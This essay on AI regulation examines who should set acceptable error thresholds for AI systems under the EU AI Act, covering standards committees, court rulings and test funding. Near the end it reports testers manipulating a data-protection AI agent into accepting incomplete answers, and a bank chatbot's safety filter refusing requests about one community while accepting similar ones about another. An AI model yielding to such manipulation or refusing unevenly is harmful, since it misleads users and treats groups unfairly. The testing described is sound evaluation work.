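An authority that approves a tool for sorting chest X-rays has to choose a minimum sensitivity, and it cannot determine the right figure by testing. A trial might show that the tool misses 5 per cent of urgent cases. Whether a hospital should accept that depends on what happens to the patients it misses, how many healthy people a more sensitive tool would wrongly flag, and how long patients would wait for a radiologist without the tool.

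Proposals for closing the gap in AI law often treat this choice as part of a larger technical task. It helps to separate four jobs:

- choosing the acceptable level of error or risk;
- inventing a test that shows whether a product meets it;
- running the test;
- paying for the work.

For car brakes, governments agreed on the stopping distance, experts at the United Nations wrote the test, a technical service runs it and the manufacturer pays. A company that sells a hiring tool under the AI Act could do all four jobs itself, because the draft standard on risk management lets it set its own limits. Licensed private regulators would design and run the tests, but the government would still choose the acceptable level of risk. Engineers may well be the best people to design a test, but that gives them no special right to decide how many mistakes other people should accept.

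### What a measurement leaves open

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) starts with an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8 per cent in detecting melanoma. If 200 people in 100,000 have melanoma, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is also right 99.8 per cent of the time, but it misses all 200.

Developers therefore use other measures. Recall is the share of melanomas that the tool finds. Precision is the share of the people it flags who really have one. The F-score combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, and a parameter *β* sets how much weight recall gets:

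$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Two imaginary tools screen a group that includes 100 melanoma patients. Tool A finds 60 of them and flags 15 healthy people, so its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.6. Tool B finds 90 and flags 90 healthy people, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 0.9. With *β* = 1, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.64. With *β* = 2, A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.78.

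So which tool is "more accurate" depends on *β*. Tool B finds 30 more cancers and sends 75 more healthy people to a dermatologist. Most people would probably choose B because of how they feel about cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend reporting the measures separately so that others can see the trade-off. Someone must then set a limit for each measure.

If the tool is compared with a doctor, somebody still has to decide whether to compare it with an average doctor or the best one. If the tool replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it should do better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower standard may be enough. They conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" for the AI Act's high-risk uses. This is a good argument against a single threshold for all of those uses, but each use could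 still have its own.

Designing the test also involves some value judgments. A developer can balance the test images by sex and by ethnicity and still have too few images of black women to tell how well the tool works for them. Whoever chooses the acceptable level of risk should therefore also approve the measure and the groups the test must cover.

### A public authority could fix the number

Levy and Perl would have a public authority set the failure probability it tolerates, δ, and the operating domain, ε, before anyone tests a system. The operating domain is the range of inputs the system must handle. Developers would help define ε because they know what their systems will encounter, but they could not choose δ, which Levy and Perl say must be "stipulated externally" before a test can have a clear result. The sampling tool RoMA would then only have to check whether the system stays within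 δ.

They compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for faster travel, though not every driver below it is safe. The authority would publish δ and the reasons for it, so that people affected by the system could object and anyone could repeat the test against the same figure.

Levy and Perl do not say how the authority should choose δ. In their example of an automatic brake, they borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours without asking what drivers and pedestrians would accept. A brake that failed far more often than that could still save many lives.

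Even so, a published number makes it much easier to see what is at stake. Suppose a benefits office uses software to screen one million claims a year for fraud, and the law limits false positives to 1 per cent of honest claims. Since nearly all claims are honest, the limit permits up to 10,000 wrongly flagged people a year. If 5,000 claims are fraudulent and the software catches 4,000 of them, then at the limit it also flags

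$$995{,}000 \times 0.01 = 9{,}950$$

honest claimants. About seven in ten of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. A minister might sign off on "1 per cent" quite easily and hesitate over 10,000 letters to honest people.

### Fundamental rights and the single number

The harm from those 10,000 mistakes depends on what the letters say, which a limit on false positives doesn't take into account. A request for a missing payslip is a nuisance, whereas the Dutch tax authority demanded that families repay entire benefits.

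An overall limit also doesn't account for who bears the mistakes. Suppose 100,000 of the million claimants belong to a minority, and half of the 10,000 false positives fall on them. Their false positive rate is about 5 per cent and everyone else's is about 0.6 per cent, yet the software meets the overall limit. The authority could set a limit for each group, but it would have to decide which groups to include. Levy and Perl don't try to solve this, since their certificate excludes fairness.

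A deeper objection is that rights belong to individuals. A woman whom the office wrongly accuses of fraud has a complaint even if the office made only 9,000 such mistakes that year. People accept a failure rate for brakes partly because a brake failure doesn't involve accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

However, leaving out the number doesn't prevent the mistakes. Any office that screens claims has a false positive rate, and without a limit, that rate depends on how someone configured the software. It seems better to set a ceiling on the rate, overall and for each group, and to give every flagged person a right to a prompt human review. The ceiling should not become a defence against individual complaints, which is a risk because Levy and Perl suggest that a certified failure rate could serve as a benchmark in legal disputes.

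### What happens when nobody chooses

Just Security argued in June 2026 that if public bodies don't specify what compliance means, providers will. Providers have to put something in their technical documentation, so they write their own definitions of adequate accuracy or human review, and courts may later rely on those definitions.

Some of these decisions aren't technical. The AI Act requires a system to be accurate and to allow effective human oversight, but people may not be able to oversee the most accurate version effectively. The Act doesn't rank the two requirements, so the provider has to decide which takes priority.

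Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, left so much to later regulations that critics complained they couldn't tell what it would require. Just Security attributes the bill's failure to this vagueness. The criticism certainly hurt the bill, but it lapsed in January 2025 because the session of Parliament ended, so its failure is weaker evidence against leaving details to later regulations than Just Security suggests.

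Just Security proposes that lawyers and engineers draft each provision together, because if one group writes the text and the other only reviews it, the first group's vocabulary tends to remain. It also proposes that research funders encourage projects to produce frameworks both groups can use. It concedes that neither remedy would close the gap alone, since standards bodies would still lack money and companies would still have an incentive to keep the rules loose.

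Both remedies would probably produce clearer rules, but a clear rule can still let the provider choose the acceptable level of risk. Just Security's test for a good rule is more useful than its remedies. The test is whether a regulator can use the rule to compare the provider's system with something other than the provider's own choices. The draft standard on risk management fails this test.

The usual reply is that only providers know enough to write the rules. The European Commission made a version of this argument in a February 2026 letter to the European Ombudsman, saying that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise and that strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the companies that have it.

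That is a strong argument for involving providers in the design of tests. They can also tell an authority how much it would cost to halve the error rate, which the authority needs to know to avoid setting an impossible limit. But a company that knows its software flags 1 per cent of honest claimants has no special insight into whether those people should bear the mistake, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

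### Who sits on the standards committee

A standards committee looks like a reasonable compromise, because companies would share the decision with consumer groups, unions and academics. How well this works depends on who takes part, and there is contradictory evidence about who sits on JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act's standards.

The European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with the committee's members, finds that large multinational companies are over-represented in the European standards bodies and hold considerable influence. Outsiders can't easily check the committee's makeup, because its membership list shows which national body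 appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the Commission has no official statistics.

Both accounts could be true, because a headcount doesn't measure influence. Gornet found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money to take part. In a questionnaire, an academic who fits meetings around teaching counts the same as each member of a corporate team, but the academic probably changes fewer sentences in the draft.

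Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations with between five and 4,000 employees, including the French AI developer Mistral and the German defence company Helsing. Only a few actively helped write the standards. Most of the smaller ones took part rarely or irregularly, and several thought the process favoured large corporations. They also worried about the cost of complying. Estimates ranged from about €100,000 to €300,000 a year, and some expected managers to spend 10 to 20 per cent of their time on standards. A start-up with 15 employees that expects these costs is unlikely to also send someone to committee meetings.

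The cost estimates come from companies that would benefit from lighter rules. Kilian also runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI association. The finding on participation is more reliable because it matches Gornet's.

Small businesses have some power on the committee. Their European association leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But the law also regulates start-ups that sell hiring software, and they may want loose limits as much as large companies do. Job applicants and benefit claimants depend on consumer groups, unions and equality bodies to speak for them.

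Committees also tend to avoid the hardest choices. Gornet found that standards bodies were "playing it safe" with general standards that repeat much of what ethics charters say. Gornet wants them to write standards for particular uses instead, much like the sector layer in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. Such standards could set precise limits, but a committee on hiring software would then have to decide how many good applicants a tool may wrongly reject, and its members have no public mandate to make that decision.

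### What the Commission can do about a standard

The Commission has some control over what the committee produces. Its own staff review each finished AI standard and check, among other things, that the tests are reproducible and that the text leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The Commission also ruled ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, unsuitable for the AI Act, partly because that standard uses a different concept of risk.

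The Commission can reject a standard whose approach to risk doesn't fit the law, but it says it has no power to interfere in the technical content while the committee is drafting. It could write a limit itself through common specifications once the legal conditions were met. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, although it said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

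Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the process was neither transparent nor balanced. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes. The Ombudsman's decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its reviews were meaningful, but suggested ways to make the process more open.

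### When a standard becomes law

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make the committee's membership a public concern. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder's lawsuit against a supplier over defective stone depended partly on a harmonised standard. The Court held that such standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor closely how the standards bodies write them.

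The other case, *Public.Resource.Org*, began when two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of some harmonised standards and it refused. A lower court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling because it found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024).

The Commission interprets the 2024 ruling narrowly. It holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that the ruling therefore gives the public no right to drafts, agendas or minutes. Of the AI Act standards, the Journal has cited only EN 18286, on quality management. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, points out that the Court took no position on minutes or lists of participants.

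Interested parties can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. But if the draft contained a limit on wrongful rejections, they couldn't find out which members had asked for it or what stricter limits the committee had turned down. A parliament would normally debate the same limit in public before voting on it.

The 2024 ruling also affects how standards bodies earn money. Kilian and colleagues say a standard usually costs €100 to €300, so buying all of the roughly 35 planned AI documents would cost a company €3,500 to €10,500. In December 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC sued the Commission to protect their copyright. Kilian and colleagues support free access, but warn that Europe could lose the contributions of the international bodies.

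### Who pays for inventing tests

Developing a new test costs much more than buying an existing one, and companies have little commercial reason to fund the development. A provider that develops a good robustness test can't easily stop its rivals from using it, and its own product might fail the test.

The EU funds some groups to take part in standard-setting. According to the Commission, the European consumer association for standards receives an average of €1.37 million a year, the environmental coalition €833,000, the trade union confederation €366,000 and the small business association €1.65 million. That is about €4.2 million a year for standards of every kind, including AI. The money pays for technical meetings, policy work and publicity, which helps these groups argue about a test, but it isn't meant for developing one in a laboratory.

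In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether anyone was developing the benchmarks that Article 15 of the AI Act tells the Commission to encourage. Governments fund related research elsewhere, most visibly at Britain's AI Security Institute, but the institute's initial £100 million is small compared with the $1 billion or more that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in evaluation.

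If developers pay for most of the research, the best tests will probably address the risks developers care about. A levy on providers could raise the same money and let a public body choose the projects, much as the Gujarat experiment paid auditors from a central pool.

### Turning experience into better tests

Every company that tests a product learns something about testing, but it usually keeps the lesson to itself. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, propose a five-stage cycle for collecting such lessons:

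1. **Map:** turn the legal requirement into a test or procedure.
2. **Assess:** carry it out.
3. **Report:** record the results in a form that others can compare.
4. **Learn:** gather lessons from many reports, including failures.
5. **Adapt:** change the product, the official guidance, the standard or the law.

They tried the first stages on a customer-service chatbot at a Luxembourg bank. The project started with seven categories of possible bias, such as country of origin. A workshop with customer-service staff helped expand the list to eleven, and the staff then outlined more than a hundred test cases in English, French and German. Thousands of test runs revealed no open discrimination. But the chatbot's safety filter refused some requests that mentioned one community and accepted similar ones that mentioned another.

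The bank decided to fix the problem. It wasn't a serious incident, so the AI Act didn't require the bank to tell a regulator, and other banks with similar filters would not have heard about it through official channels. The case also weakens the claim that only engineers know enough to design a test, since the people who talk to customers every day supplied much of the test's content.

A second trial involved Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps companies assess data protection risks. Legal experts played the national authority in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test products under official supervision. The agent performed differently in English, Italian and French, and testers could manipulate it into accepting incomplete answers. Covenance had to pay for all the computing, which limited the number of tests. If small companies can afford only small tests,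 regulators will learn mostly from large companies. The testers also had no data protection specialist, so they had to assume which answers were correct.

Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that these trials had no comparison group, so the results don't show that their cycle improves anything. They cite a review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found little evidence that benefits to the participating firms improved regulation more widely. European standards also take years, while a company can change its tests within weeks, so the product may be quite different by the time a standard is ready. EU countries have until August 2027 to set up their AI sandboxes.

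Buscemi and colleagues hope that records of how assessors handled missing thresholds will inform future standards. An authority could learn from such records which limits are achievable and what they cost to meet. But the records could also turn early habits into rules. If the first ten fraud-screening tools each flag 2 per cent of honest claimants, a committee could easily adopt 2 per cent as the state of the art, even though no one had consulted the claimants.
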